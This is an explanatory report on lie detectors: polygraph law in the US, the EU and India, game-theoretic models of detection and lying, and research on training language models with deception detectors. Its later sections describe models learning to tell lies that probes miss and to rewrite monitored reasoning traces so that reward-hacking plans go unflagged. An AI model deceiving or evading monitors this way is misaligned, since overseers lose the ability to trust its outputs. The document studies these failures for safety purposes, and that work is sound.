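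Congress had not decided on the money by early December 2026. International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reports that none of the 12 annual spending bills for 2027 had become law by 30 November, and a temporary measure was funding the government until 11 December. According to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*, the two chambers had not even agreed on the total for defence.

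In the meantime, the Pentagon has used its existing polygraphs more. Examiners tested about 50 officers on the Joint Staff after the press reported that the war against Iran had depleted American weapons stocks. Marion Oswald, a law professor whom Qubit cites, thinks such testing serves mainly to intimidate people and extract confessions. If so, better evidence about accuracy may not change much. JASON, which considered voice stress analysis useless, similarly joked that a cardboard box covered in foil would cost far less and could still make people more truthful if they believed it worked.

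### American law and the government exemption

The main federal limit on lie detectors in the United States is the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. It prohibits most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that a worker or applicant take a lie detector test. They also can't use test results or punish someone for refusing. The Act applies to polygraphs, voice stress analysers and "any other similar device" used to give an opinion about a person's honesty.

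The Act allows polygraphs in a few private-sector cases. An employer investigating a theft, for example, may ask an employee it reasonably suspects to take one. Some security firms and drug companies may also test applicants. The largest exemption covers federal, state and local governments as employers, so the Act doesn't limit the Pentagon's tests of its own staff. The Pentagon can also have some contractors' employees tested.

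George Maschke had held a security clearance for more than 11 years when he applied to the FBI in 1994. In Undark's *Polygraphs Aren’t Very Accurate. Are There Better Options?* he says that he told the truth in his polygraph test, but the examiner accused him of hiding contacts with foreign intelligence agencies, and he lost his chance of a career there. A private company would generally have broken the law by asking him to take the test.

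Two federal directives set out what people with security clearances must report and how officials decide who is eligible. Biometric Update examined both and found that neither authorises using eye movements or a computer's credibility score as evidence. This is more a gap than a prohibition, because the Director of National Intelligence could issue a new directive allowing it.

American courts rarely admit polygraph results as evidence, but a test can help convict someone even if the jury never sees the result. Police can use a polygraph during an interrogation and tell a suspect he failed when he passed. If he then confesses, the jury may hear the confession. The psychologists Ben Denkinger and William Iacono found 56 people in a national register of exonerations who had taken a polygraph and then falsely confessed. Examiners reached a definite verdict in 36 of these cases and correctly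 cleared the suspect in only eight. These figures don't give the polygraph's overall error rate, because the register contains only wrongful convictions.

### Emotions and polygraphs in EU law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The ban doesn't mention lying, which isn't an emotion, so its effect on lie detectors depends partly on how regulators and courts interpret it.

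The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban as also covering systems that infer intentions. But it applies only to systems that use biometric data, which includes facial expressions and typing rhythm, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25*. The Commission also treats recruitment as part of the workplace, so an interview like Baker's could be illegal in the EU if the software inferred an applicant's emotions or intentions from their face or voice.

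Police and border authorities have more freedom. The AI Act classifies "polygraphs or similar tools" used by these authorities as high-risk. A high-risk system is legal as long as no other law forbids it, but its provider has to assess the risks, check the quality of the data, keep records and make human oversight possible. A new version of iBorderCtrl would probably have to meet these requirements, but the Act wouldn't automatically ban it.

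These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through an amendment that took effect in July 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the new date for policing, migration and employment. The ban on inferring emotions at work remains in force. The Act doesn't cover systems that governments use exclusively for defence or national security, so a European army could probably build its own version of Polygraph Next.

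### Compulsory tests in India

In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court ruled that nobody may force a person, including a criminal suspect, to take a polygraph, a brain-based test or narcoanalysis, in which an examiner questions someone who has been drugged. It held that compulsion would violate the constitutional rights against self-incrimination and to personal liberty. The ruling applies no matter how accurate the test is, although the judges also had doubts about accuracy.

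Suspects may still volunteer, with safeguards such as access to a lawyer and a magistrate's record of their consent. Courts can't admit the result of a voluntary test as evidence, but they can admit something the police find with its help, such as a weapon. The *Selvi* ruling came two years after a judge in Maharashtra relied on a brain test to convict Aditi Sharma of murder. She had agreed to the test, so a ban on forced testing might not have prevented it, but under *Selvi* the prosecution could not have used the result against her.

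In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that calls for protecting mental privacy, which bears on lie detection by brain scan. The recommendation isn't binding, and it does little to settle what a government may do with a polygraph or a chatbot.

### Does a language model that reads text count?

Most of these rules date from when lie detectors were devices that measured the body. A language model can rate the honesty of an email or a written answer from the text alone, and it is often unclear whether such a model is legally a lie detector.

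| Rule | What is settled | What is open for a tool that reads only text |
|---|---|---|
| US Employee Polygraph Protection Act | Most private employers can't use polygraphs or voice stress analysers, with a few exceptions for polygraphs | Whether the software is a "similar device" |
| Massachusetts lie detector law | The definition includes written examinations | Whether analysing an old email is an examination |
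| EU ban on inferring emotions | It applies at work and in education | Whether courts will agree with the Commission that text is outside it |
| EU high-risk list | It includes police and border polygraphs | Whether the software is a "similar tool" |
| *Selvi* ruling in India | The police can't force a suspect to take any of the three kinds of test | Whether the ruling extends to words a suspect has already written |

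An American employer has a fairly good argument that the federal Act doesn't cover such a tool. All the devices the Act names record some bodily response, including stress in the voice. The Labor Department's regulations also exclude written and oral honesty tests from the definition of a lie detector, even if a machine scores them, and an applicant's essay that a language model marks for honesty closely resembles such a test. But the definition depends on whether someone uses the device to reach an opinion about honesty, and a computer running a language model can be used that way. Courts don't appear to have ruled on the question.

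It is also unclear whether the Act covers scanning old emails, because it is about making someone take or submit to a test. An employee who doesn't know that a manager has pasted her messages into a chatbot hasn't obviously done either. The same problem could arise in Massachusetts, although its law is broader. It covers any device or written examination used to detect deception, so it is much more likely than the Act to apply to an essay that a model scores during recruitment.

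Under the European Commission's guidelines, the EU ban on inferring emotions doesn't cover systems that use written text without biometric data, as CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* explains. A small design change could therefore bring a system under the ban. The ban doesn't apply to a model that only reads an applicant's typed answers, but it may apply if the model also uses typing rhythm to infer intentions.

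The Commission's guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, which could reject this exemption and decide that the ban extends to text. The ban refers to inferring emotions and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes the biometric data condition from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system.

Even then, a vendor could argue that a tool that only estimates whether people believe what they wrote infers neither emotions nor intentions. That argument is weaker if lying requires an intention to deceive, as the standard philosophical definition holds. Whether a product is legal could therefore depend on how lying is defined, a dispute that researchers can mostly set aside when they test AI models.

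The AI Act can still apply to a text-reading tool that falls outside the ban. Its high-risk list includes systems that evaluate job candidates, whether or not they use biometric data, and some systems that help officials assess the evidence in asylum claims. A model that scored asylum interviews for honesty might count as one of the latter even if it weren't similar to a polygraph. The Commission published draft guidelines on the list in May 2026, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that even the final version won't be binding. EU data protection law also limits what employers can do with personal messages.

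A manager who asks an ordinary chatbot about one email is harder to regulate, because the chatbot's developer didn't design or sell it for judging employees. The employer may take on legal duties by using it that way, but nobody can enforce them without first finding out about the use. Baker could sue because he knew he had taken a video interview and later learned how the software had analysed it. An employee whose manager consulted a chatbot in private would probably not know there was anything to complain about.

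## The argument that better detection breeds better deception

Laws that restrict who has to take a lie detector test don't address the worry that using a detector at all might make lies harder to detect. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a survey led by researchers at Peking University, describes a "co-evolutionary arms race" in which efforts to reduce deception in AI models act as selection pressures that lead to more covert deception.

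Detection pressure is any process by which being flagged makes a behaviour rarer. People apply it to lying to reduce the number of lies, but it may instead lead to evasion, which is continued deception that the detector no longer flags. Both outcomes reduce the number of flags, so a tester who sees only the flags can't tell them apart.

### Four processes that people call an arms race

The most familiar way detection leads to better deception is that deceivers learn from being caught. Suppose an employee claims expenses for taxi rides he never took, and the company's software flags the claims because they are all round numbers. Next time he claims £19.40 instead of £20. To improve like this, he has to find out or guess what gave him away and then get another chance, which he won't get if the company fires him. A language model that keeps no memory between conversations can't carry such a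 lesson from one to the next.

Training can produce a similar result even if the model doesn't understand what is happening or know that the detector exists. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector flags its answers, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those answers less likely. If some lies happen to escape the detector, training can make whatever produced them more common.

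Developers can also create detection pressure by choosing which models to keep. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models, of which 50 are honest, 40 deceive in ways its detector flags, and 10 deceive in ways it misses. The company never uses the detector in training, but it discards every model that fails the test. Of the 60 models left, 10 are deceptive, so the share of deceptive models has fallen from 50% to 17%. This helps, but the detector can't catch any of the deceptive models that remain. Although this selection doesn't make any model better at deceiving, undetected deception can still be common among the models that pass. If only five of the original candidates had been honest and 85 had failed the test, 10 of the 15 models that passed would be deceptive.

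Finally, a deceiver can learn about a detector without being tested by it. A job applicant might read that liars tend to say "I" less often and add a few to her cover letter. Developers could also end up training later language models on text that describes detectors. Keeping test results secret might stop the employee with the taxi receipts, but it wouldn't prevent this kind of learning.

### The premises of the argument

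These processes differ in how they work, but the argument that they lead to evasion has the same structure each time:

1. Deception pays better than honesty as long as nobody detects it.
2. The detector misses some lies, and it misses them predictably.
3. The detector's verdicts feed back on the deceiver, by changing what it does or whether it survives.
4. Evasion is easier to reach than honesty.
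5. Therefore detection pressure will tend to produce evasion and not honesty.

Published knowledge is a partial exception, because it can replace the feedback in the third premise. An applicant who has read what a detector looks for doesn't need to learn it by failing a test.

### What a lie earns

Some simple arithmetic shows why it matters that the missed lies are predictable. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained language models on simulated human ratings, which they based on a score of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. If the detector catches every lie with the same probability *p*, the average score for lying is

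2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*

Telling the truth always earns 1, so lying does worse once *p* exceeds one third. A detector that caught only 40% of lies would reduce the average score for lying to 0.8, which suggests that even a fairly poor detector could make honesty the better policy.

A harsher penalty would reduce the required detection rate further. If a detected lie scored −7, lying would earn 2 − 9*p*, which is less than honesty earns once *p* exceeds one ninth. False alarms raise the required rate because they make honesty less rewarding. If the detector wrongly flags a share *f* of truthful answers, and those answers also score −1, honesty earns only 1 − 2*f*. The detector then has to catch more than (1 + 2*f*)/3 of lies, or 40% if *f* is 10%. Cundy and Gleave avoided this problem by assuming that a more careful reviewer would check every flagged answer.

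All of this assumes that the detector is equally likely to catch any lie. Suppose instead that it catches every lie except the 20% that quote a statistic. It still catches 80% of lies, and the average lie earns −0.4. But a lie that quotes a statistic earns 2, so a deceiver who learns to quote one does better than an honest speaker. If all deceivers learn this, the true positive rate falls from 80% to zero, even though the detector hasn't changed. A harsher penalty wouldn't help because the detector never catches these lies.

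A blind spot is rarely this complete. If the detector catches the best-hidden type of lie with probability *r*, a deceiver who tells that type earns an average of 2 − 3*r*, which is less than honesty earns only if *r* is more than one third. A deceiver who can choose between types of lie will care about *r*, but published accuracy figures usually average over the types the researchers happened to test.

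This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Cundy and Gleave quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A low score from a lie detector may be good evidence of honesty while nobody is trying to get one. Once people try to get low scores, or training rewards models for them, those people and models may find ways to get them without being honest.

Goodhart's law doesn't specify how quickly a measure will fail, or whether it will fail completely. In one set of Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the models became mostly deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. That threshold is about twice the detection rate at which honesty should become the better strategy if all lies are equally easy to catch, which fits the idea that models can learn during training to tell the lies that are harder to catch.

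### How secure the premises are

People don't always gain by deceiving others, even when nobody detects it. A patient who wants the right treatment has little to gain by lying to her doctor about her symptoms. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) mathematically models a speaker and a listener whose interests partly align. In this model, a detector that catches fewer than half of all lies can make complete honesty possible in equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009), lying itself carries a penalty, which rises faster as the lie gets bigger. Most speakers in that model exaggerate, but only by a limited amount.

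These are good reasons to doubt that detectors will lead to evasion everywhere. But people mostly want lie detectors for situations where someone has a reason to lie, so the premise is most likely to hold where a detector is most useful.

A tester could challenge the premise that misses are predictable by choosing among detectors at random. Suppose she has five detectors, each with a different blind spot, and secretly picks one at random for each test. A lie designed to get past one of them will fail against the other four, so it will earn only −0.4 on average. This works only if the blind spots differ, and detectors trained on the same examples might all miss the same lies. A single fixed classifier is more predictable because it normally gives the same verdict on the same text.

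A developer could also limit feedback by using a detector only to study finished models, without training on its verdicts or telling the models about them. But a detector is useful only if someone acts on what it finds. If the developer scraps a flagged model and trains another, the verdict has affected which model the developer keeps.

Still, the amount of feedback matters. Picking one model out of 1,024 uses no more information than ten yes-or-no answers. Training can use a detector's results on many thousands of responses, so it has far more chances to find a blind spot. The objection therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that occasionally testing models with a detector is much safer than constantly training them against it.

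The claim that evasion is easier to reach than honesty is the hardest to defend in general. An honest speaker only has to report what they believe, while someone evading a detector needs a false story and a way to disguise it. A model that is honest when training begins doesn't have to change to stay honest, and Cundy and Gleave found that penalising a model for straying far from an honest starting point could keep it honest.

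A murderer under questioning, on the other hand, may find it easier to change a few details of his story than to confess and perhaps spend life in prison. Whether honesty or evasion is easier depends on where the deceiver starts and what he would lose by telling the truth. Someone who predicts an arms race in a particular case therefore needs evidence about that case, since evasion will not necessarily be easier than honesty.

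### When better detection leads to more lies

Economists have found that detection can backfire even if lies don't become harder to detect, because people may lie more often to make up for the lies that fail. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) gives the example of politicians who always want war and voters who want war only when it is good for them. The voters can't observe whether a war would be good for them, but they know how often the politicians lie and update their beliefs accordingly.

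Suppose 300 of 1,000 possible wars would be good, and voters support a war if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being good. Without a lie detector, a politician does best by telling the truth about all 300 good wars and calling 300 of the 700 bad ones (43%) good. Voters then hear 600 claims that a war is good, and half are true, which is just enough for them to support all 600 wars. If she lied any more often, they would stop believing her.

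Now suppose that fact-checkers expose 30% of lies. If the politician still told 300 lies, they would expose 90 and miss 210. Of the 510 unexposed claims that a war was good, 59% would be true. This is more than she needs to persuade the voters, so she can tell more lies. She does best by telling about 429 lies, of which fact-checkers expose 129 and miss 300. Half of the unexposed claims are then true, as before.

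More generally, if the fact-checkers expose each lie with probability *q*, the probability that she lies about a bad war is

0.3 / (0.7(1 − *q*))

This rises from 43% without detection to 61% when *q* is 0.3, and it reaches 100% when *q* is about 0.57. Up to that point the voters gain nothing from the fact-checkers. They support 300 good wars and 300 bad ones and reject the other 400, which are all bad, so they decide correctly 700 times out of 1,000. They would do equally well by rejecting every war.

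Once the detection rate passes 57%, the politician's best strategy becomes rather strange. Voters begin to benefit only then, because she is already lying about every bad war.

| Share of lies exposed | Bad wars she calls good | Good wars she calls bad | Voters' decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 0% | 70% |
| 30% | 61% | 0% | 70% |
| 57% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 70% | 96% | 33% | 77% |
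| 90% | 97% | 77% | 91% |

At a detection rate of 70%, she gets more wars by calling a third of the good ones bad, about 531 compared with 510 if she called every war good. If fact-checkers expose such a lie, they prove that the war is good, and the voters support it. If they miss it, the voters still think there is a 50% chance that the war is good, so they support it anyway. Counting her lies would be a poor way to judge the fact-checkers at this point, because she lies far more than she did without them, yet the voters make better decisions.

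Min and Ederer's result depends on the politician being able to commit to a rate of lying before she learns whether a particular war is good, and on the voters knowing that rate. Without that commitment, she would be tempted to lie about every bad war. If she did, and there were no fact-checkers, only 30% of her claims would be true and the voters would ignore them.

Min and Ederer find that the main result can hold even if the politician's commitment binds only some of the time. In the example with 300 good wars, it holds if her commitment binds at least 57% of the time without detection, or at least 39% of the time with a detection rate of 30%. Below these levels, she persuades nobody when she calls a war good, so she does best by calling good wars bad and hoping that the fact-checkers expose her. Better detection then helps both her and the voters, until it makes her credible again when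 she calls a war good. The voters can then end up worse off than before.

Few human liars can commit to lying at a set rate. A language model may come closer, because its weights usually stay fixed after training and a tester can measure how often it lies. But that rate may be an unintended result of training. The model follows the politician's strategy only if something has adjusted the rate so that it persuades people as often as possible.

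The politician also loses nothing by being caught except the chance to persuade voters about that war. Min and Ederer acknowledge that a dislike of being caught would largely work against their result. The model doesn't apply to an employee who would lose his job over a single lie.

### Vague claims and other models

What a speaker is allowed to say makes a large difference. If the politician can say that a war is "either good or bad", she never has to lie. She can say this about all 300 good wars and 300 of the bad ones, and admit that the other 400 are bad. The voters learn exactly as much as they did without fact-checkers, and even a perfect lie detector would flag nothing. Min and Ederer also show that lie detection stops mattering when there are three or more possible states of the world instead of two, because the speaker can then find a strategy that works equally well at any detection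 rate.

In *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection*, the listener has to spend resources to check a claim. In the equilibrium that is best for the listener, speakers with the best news make precise, truthful claims, and speakers with the worst news imitate them. The listener checks some of these claims at random. Speakers with middling news stay vague and the listener never checks them, so vagueness does not always mean that a speaker has the most to hide.

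In other models, detection can reduce lying. Min and Ederer contrast their result with earlier work by Dziuda and Salas, who found that detection makes lying less common when speakers can't commit in advance. Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025), in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, found both effects in a single model. When the true positive rate is low, a more accurate detector increases lying because claims that pass the test become more persuasive. Once the rate is high, further improvements deter lying.

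Because of false alarms, the best detector in that model has an intermediate true positive rate rather than catching as many lies as possible. It may even flag a smaller share of disinformation when the classifier behind it improves.

These models assume that everyone already understands the detector, so none includes a deceiver who gradually discovers its blind spots. They show how the number of lies can change, but they are weak evidence about whether a particular technology will lead to more sophisticated lies. They also show that a weak detector can fail to help anyone even if deceivers never learn to evade it.

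### Did lie detection lead to self-deception?

Evolution may have produced a much older example of the arms race. The biologist Robert Trivers says in Scientific American's *The Hidden Logic of Deception* that he realised in the 1970s that self-deception could be an advantage if it made deceiving others easier. He and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), arguing that people who believe their own false claims don't show the signs, such as nervousness, that may give away people who know they are lying.

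Philosophers disagree about almost every aspect of self-deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a self-deceived person at least seems to hold a false belief, despite evidence to the contrary, because of some motive or emotion. The person may also behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. For example, a salesman who needs to believe in a bad product might sincerely recommend it to customers but never buy it for his own family.

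Von Hippel and Trivers think self-deception has other advantages. Lying takes mental effort, and a person who believes the false story avoids that effort. If others discover the truth, they may punish an honest mistake less severely than a lie. People who overestimate themselves can also appear more confident, which may win them allies or partners.

A lie detector isn't supposed to flag a false statement that the speaker believes, so even a perfect one would pass someone who was fully self-deceived. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, the risk of detection led humans to evolve this kind of self-deception, as well as the ability to lie more calmly.

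Several researchers replied to the paper when it came out. *Self-deception is adaptive in itself* (Egan, 2011) points out that self-deception has considerable benefits for the person who does it, so it may have evolved for those benefits and not as a way to deceive others. *Reviewing the logic of self-deception* (Fridland, 2011) argues that the evolutionary motive proposed in the hypothesis undermines the idea that self-deception is easy and common.

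In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that the hypothesis ignores both the moral drawbacks of deceiving people and the question of whether self-deceivers are believable. They note that what self-deceivers say often differs from what they think. They suggest that people may repeat flattering claims partly as signals to themselves, which would explain why such claims can sound like a ritual. A listener who notices this has a reason to doubt the speaker.

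Later evidence fits the hypothesis without settling it. In 2012 the psychologist Cameron Anderson showed that overconfident people seem more competent to others and have higher social status, as Scientific American reported. This suggests that an inflated self-image can influence other people. But it doesn't show that self-deception evolved because people were good at detecting lies, since overconfidence could be useful even if nobody could detect lies.

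People's poor record at detecting lies is also hard to interpret without evidence about how well our ancestors detected them. Human lie detection may never have put much pressure on liars, which would count against the hypothesis. Alternatively, the pressure may once have been strong, and self-deception may since have made lies harder to spot.

Detection could also have favoured people who were actually honest. According to Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, deceivers have a slight advantage with strangers or people they meet only a few times, but people who spend enough time together may notice signs of each other's real intentions. In a small group of people who have known each other for years, being trustworthy may be easier than constantly pretending to be. Selection would then favour honesty, as the designers of lie detectors hope training will.

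### When the race stops

The arms race can end in honesty only if every type of lie the deceiver can learn scores lower, on average, than telling the truth. If an undetected lie scores 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1, the detector has to catch more than a third of the lies of each type, even the type that is hardest to detect. A tester therefore has to measure the detector against the lies that a determined deceiver would choose.

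A detector can catch fewer lies than this if disguising a lie also makes it less useful. For instance, a fraudster might be able to get past a detector by leaving out details, but investors might then be less willing to give him money. If an undetected lie is worth *v* after he has disguised it, and the detector still catches it with probability *r*, it earns on average

*v* − *r*(*v* + 1)

If the disguise reduces the value of an undetected lie from 2 to 1.5, and the detector catches one such lie in five, lying averages 1, the same as honesty. Neither effect alone would bring the average down to 1. The fraudster would average 1.5 with the disguise and no detector, and 1.4 if the detector caught one lie in five but the disguise didn't reduce the lie's value. If the disguise reduced that value any further, or the detector caught more lies, honesty would be the better choice.

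Another way to end the race is to make honesty more rewarding. An engineer who expects to be fired for admitting a mistake has a reason to hide it and to learn what the company's investigators look for. If the company treats a prompt admission as part of doing the job well, she may gain nothing from even a successful lie, and then she has no reason to get better at lying.

Cutting off all feedback from a detector would pause the arms race, but it would not make anyone honest. Deceivers have no reason to change if they do not know the detector exists and nobody uses its results to select or train them. The detector would stay as accurate as it was until someone published how it works or started acting on its results.

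The arms race can also stop because the deceiver has won. A politician who makes only vague claims and a salesman who has come to believe in his product don't need better ways to lie. A better lie detector wouldn't catch either of them, because neither is lying any more, but their listeners may still end up with false beliefs.

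## What happens when AI systems are trained with lie detectors

Researchers can test whether detection leads to evasion much more directly on language models than on people. They can train copies of the same model, change one thing about the detector each time, and count how often each copy lies. In experiments of this kind, some models became more honest and others kept deceiving in ways the detector missed. A few features of the training explain much of the difference.

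### How the detector enters training

Cundy and Gleave imagined a developer who pays people to say which of a model's answers they prefer, which is a standard way to train chatbots. Most labellers are cheap but can't recognise a convincing lie, and they tend to prefer it to the truth. Others are careful enough to catch lies but cost too much to check every answer. The developer could use a lie detector to choose which answers the careful labellers check.

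Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of labeller by applying fixed scores to about 65,000 examples written by AI models. Each example contains background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's internal log shows that a faulty filter led the app to recommend unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that there was any incident.

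The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers train a linear probe on 5% of the examples, with labels that say which answers are deceptive.
2. The probe scores the answers in the other examples. Flagged answers go to a careful labeller and the rest go to a cheap one.
3. The labellers' scores help decide which answer in each pair counts as the preferred one.
4. The model learns to imitate the preferred answers.
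5. A second round of training uses the same preferences to push the model further towards answers that labellers would prefer.

Chance plays a part in the third step, as it would with real people. If the truthful answer has a score of *R*ₜ and the deceptive one has a score of *R*_d, the probability that the truthful answer wins is

*P* = exp(*R*ₜ) / (exp(*R*ₜ) + exp(*R*_d))

With the same scores as in the earlier payoff calculation (2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie), an undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time. A detected lie wins about 12% of the time. (Their paper gives 5% for detected lies, but the formula gives 12%.)

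The detector has no role in training after the third step. It affects the model only through the preferences, which still favour the lies the detector missed.

### The same preferences, two training methods

Cundy and Gleave tried two methods for the last step. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the existing pairs of answers. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely, and the model doesn't write any answers of its own during training.

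The other method, GRPO, lets the model try different answers. The researchers first use the preferences to train a separate reward model, which predicts how highly the labellers would score an answer. The main model then writes eight answers to each question, and training makes those that score above average more likely.

When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models trained with GRPO deceived in more than 85% of their answers, and the detector missed nearly all of these lies. The models trained with DPO deceived in fewer than 25% of their answers at any realistic detection rate. The table shows three of the trained models, which each answered 100 questions. The formula above gives the third column.

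| Method | Lies caught during labelling | Pairs in which the lie was preferred | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The model in the second row lied far more often than the labellers preferred lies, as the last two columns show. The truth won most of the comparisons it was trained on, but some lies reliably scored higher than the truth, and a model whose own answers are scored during training can learn which ones. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO gave the model too little feedback to do this. It could learn that lies win more often when the detector is worse, but it saw only one pair of answers to each question, and its own answers were never scored.

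Before any of this training, the original model deceived in 22% of its answers. In many of these answers, according to the background information, outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie. The models in the first and third rows were therefore more honest than the original, although some of the improvement may have come from the imitation step.

### What favoured honesty

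A more accurate detector helped partly because it left the reward model with fewer examples from which to learn what missed lies have in common. In 60,000 pairs, a detector that catches 70% of lies misses 18,000, whereas one that catches 99% misses 600.

The detection rate needed for honesty also depends on how well the reward model learns. Cundy and Gleave trained a stronger reward model on the actual score of each answer instead of just which answer had won. The detection rate then had to be roughly 15 percentage points higher before the models became honest. A detector that is good enough today might therefore be inadequate for a developer whose reward models learn faster.

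However, the number of missed lies doesn't fully explain the results. When the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the stronger reward model recognised as undetected rose from about 35% to 55%. Over the same range, the share of deceptive answers rose from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest improvement in the reward model alone could have caused such a large change in behaviour.

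The contrast between GRPO and DPO suggests that letting a model explore less during training also makes it more likely to be honest. But methods that let models explore and learn from their own answers generally produce better models.

It also helped to keep the model close to its starting point. GRPO subtracts a penalty from the reward, so the model is trained to maximise

*J* = *R* − *β D*

where *R* is the reward model's score and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. The constant *β* sets the size of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, around 90% of the answers were undetected lies when *β* was below 0.05. As *β* rose, deception fell towards zero. With a detector that caught about 91%, changing *β* made much less difference.

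This works only because the starting model was fairly honest. The same penalty would help preserve a deceptive model's habits. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that leading developers would accept a large penalty, since recent methods for training reasoning models use smaller and smaller values of *β*.

The detector remained useful even against the evasive models. Most answers from the model in the table's second row scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored much higher than honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies, but it would also have flagged more honest answers.

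### Larger models

Larger models might be better at exploiting a detector's mistakes, so results from small models may not apply to them. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They used a training method similar to GRPO and kept adjusting the penalty so that every model ended up about equally far from its starting point.

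With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. It also fell with size in the Qwen models when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. At detection rates of 70% or less, the trend with size was weak or uncertain in both families.

The fall from 34% to 14% is easy to overinterpret. Larger models tended to have better detectors, but even the worst detector had an AUROC above 0.98, so there was little room for improvement. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models were better at ranking undetected lies above honest answers, which should have encouraged deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the larger models were already more honest after the imitation step, which offset this effect.

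To check this, they compared two possible influences on the final rate of undetected deception: how strongly the reward model favoured undetected lies, and how often the model deceived before the last stage of training. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, they found no clear difference in their strength. This kind of analysis can't prove causation, but it suggests that part of the improvement came from starting with a more honest model rather than from better lie detection. A large model that started out deceptive might not follow the trend.

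### False alarms on unfamiliar answers

The detectors were much less practical when judging answers unlike those they were trained on. When the training and test answers came from the same collection, a detector that caught 90% of lies wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of honest answers in all but the smallest models. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tried detectors trained on a different collection, in which prompts put varying pressure on a model to deceive. In the Qwen models, these detectors wrongly flagged more than 30% of honest answers while catching the same share of lies.

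The source of the answers mattered too. Most of the experiments used answers that other AI models had written in advance. A detector trained on those answers, when set to catch a high share of lies, also flagged more than half of the honest answers that an 8-billion-parameter model had written itself.

The trained models generally didn't become much more deceptive as a result, because the detectors still caught most lies. But false positives make it more expensive to have careful labellers check every flagged answer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are lies and the detector catches 90 of them. The labellers have to check 189 answers if the false positive rate is 1%, and 3,060 if it is 30%.

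A developer could avoid this cost by penalising every flagged answer without checking it. In Cundy and Gleave's early tests of this idea, deception rose again when the detection rate went above 90%, possibly because the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results, with undetected deception settling at about 10% to 20% at detection rates of 90% or more, much the same as with careful labellers. Even a detector that wrongly flagged about half of all honest answers didn't make the models more deceptive. But the researchers didn't test whether the models' other abilities suffered, and a model penalised for half of its honest answers could easily become less useful.

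### Penalising flagged behaviour directly

In all these experiments, the detector influenced the model only through labels. A developer can also make the detector part of the reward, so the model loses points whenever the detector flags one of its outputs.

Baker and colleagues (2025) trained an AI system with a monitor that read its reasoning traces. They penalised traces that showed a plan for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Cundy and Gleave, the traces changed and no longer triggered the monitor. The penalty applied only to the traces, so this change isn't evidence that the system did less reward hacking.

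Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) used deception probes in the reward instead. The same kind of problem could arise, but Hollinsworth and colleagues report that a large enough penalty for flagged answers prevented it, as did keeping the model close enough to its starting point. So direct penalties don't always produce evasion. They may still be riskier than using a detector to help with labelling, although nobody appears to have compared the two on the same model and lies.

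Developers can also reward or penalise traces by mistake. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded reasoning traces while training some of its models. It investigated and concluded that this probably hadn't substantially affected how well people could monitor those models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly supports that conclusion, and estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI's conclusion needn't conflict with the result from Baker and colleagues, who deliberately penalised traces for what they revealed.

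Using probes directly has also had some success against problems other than lying. In an early example, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) targeted sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It used probes to detect signs of sycophancy inside reward models, then subtracted a penalty for those signs from the reward. This reduced sycophancy in several models, even though ordinary training on human preferences often rewards it.

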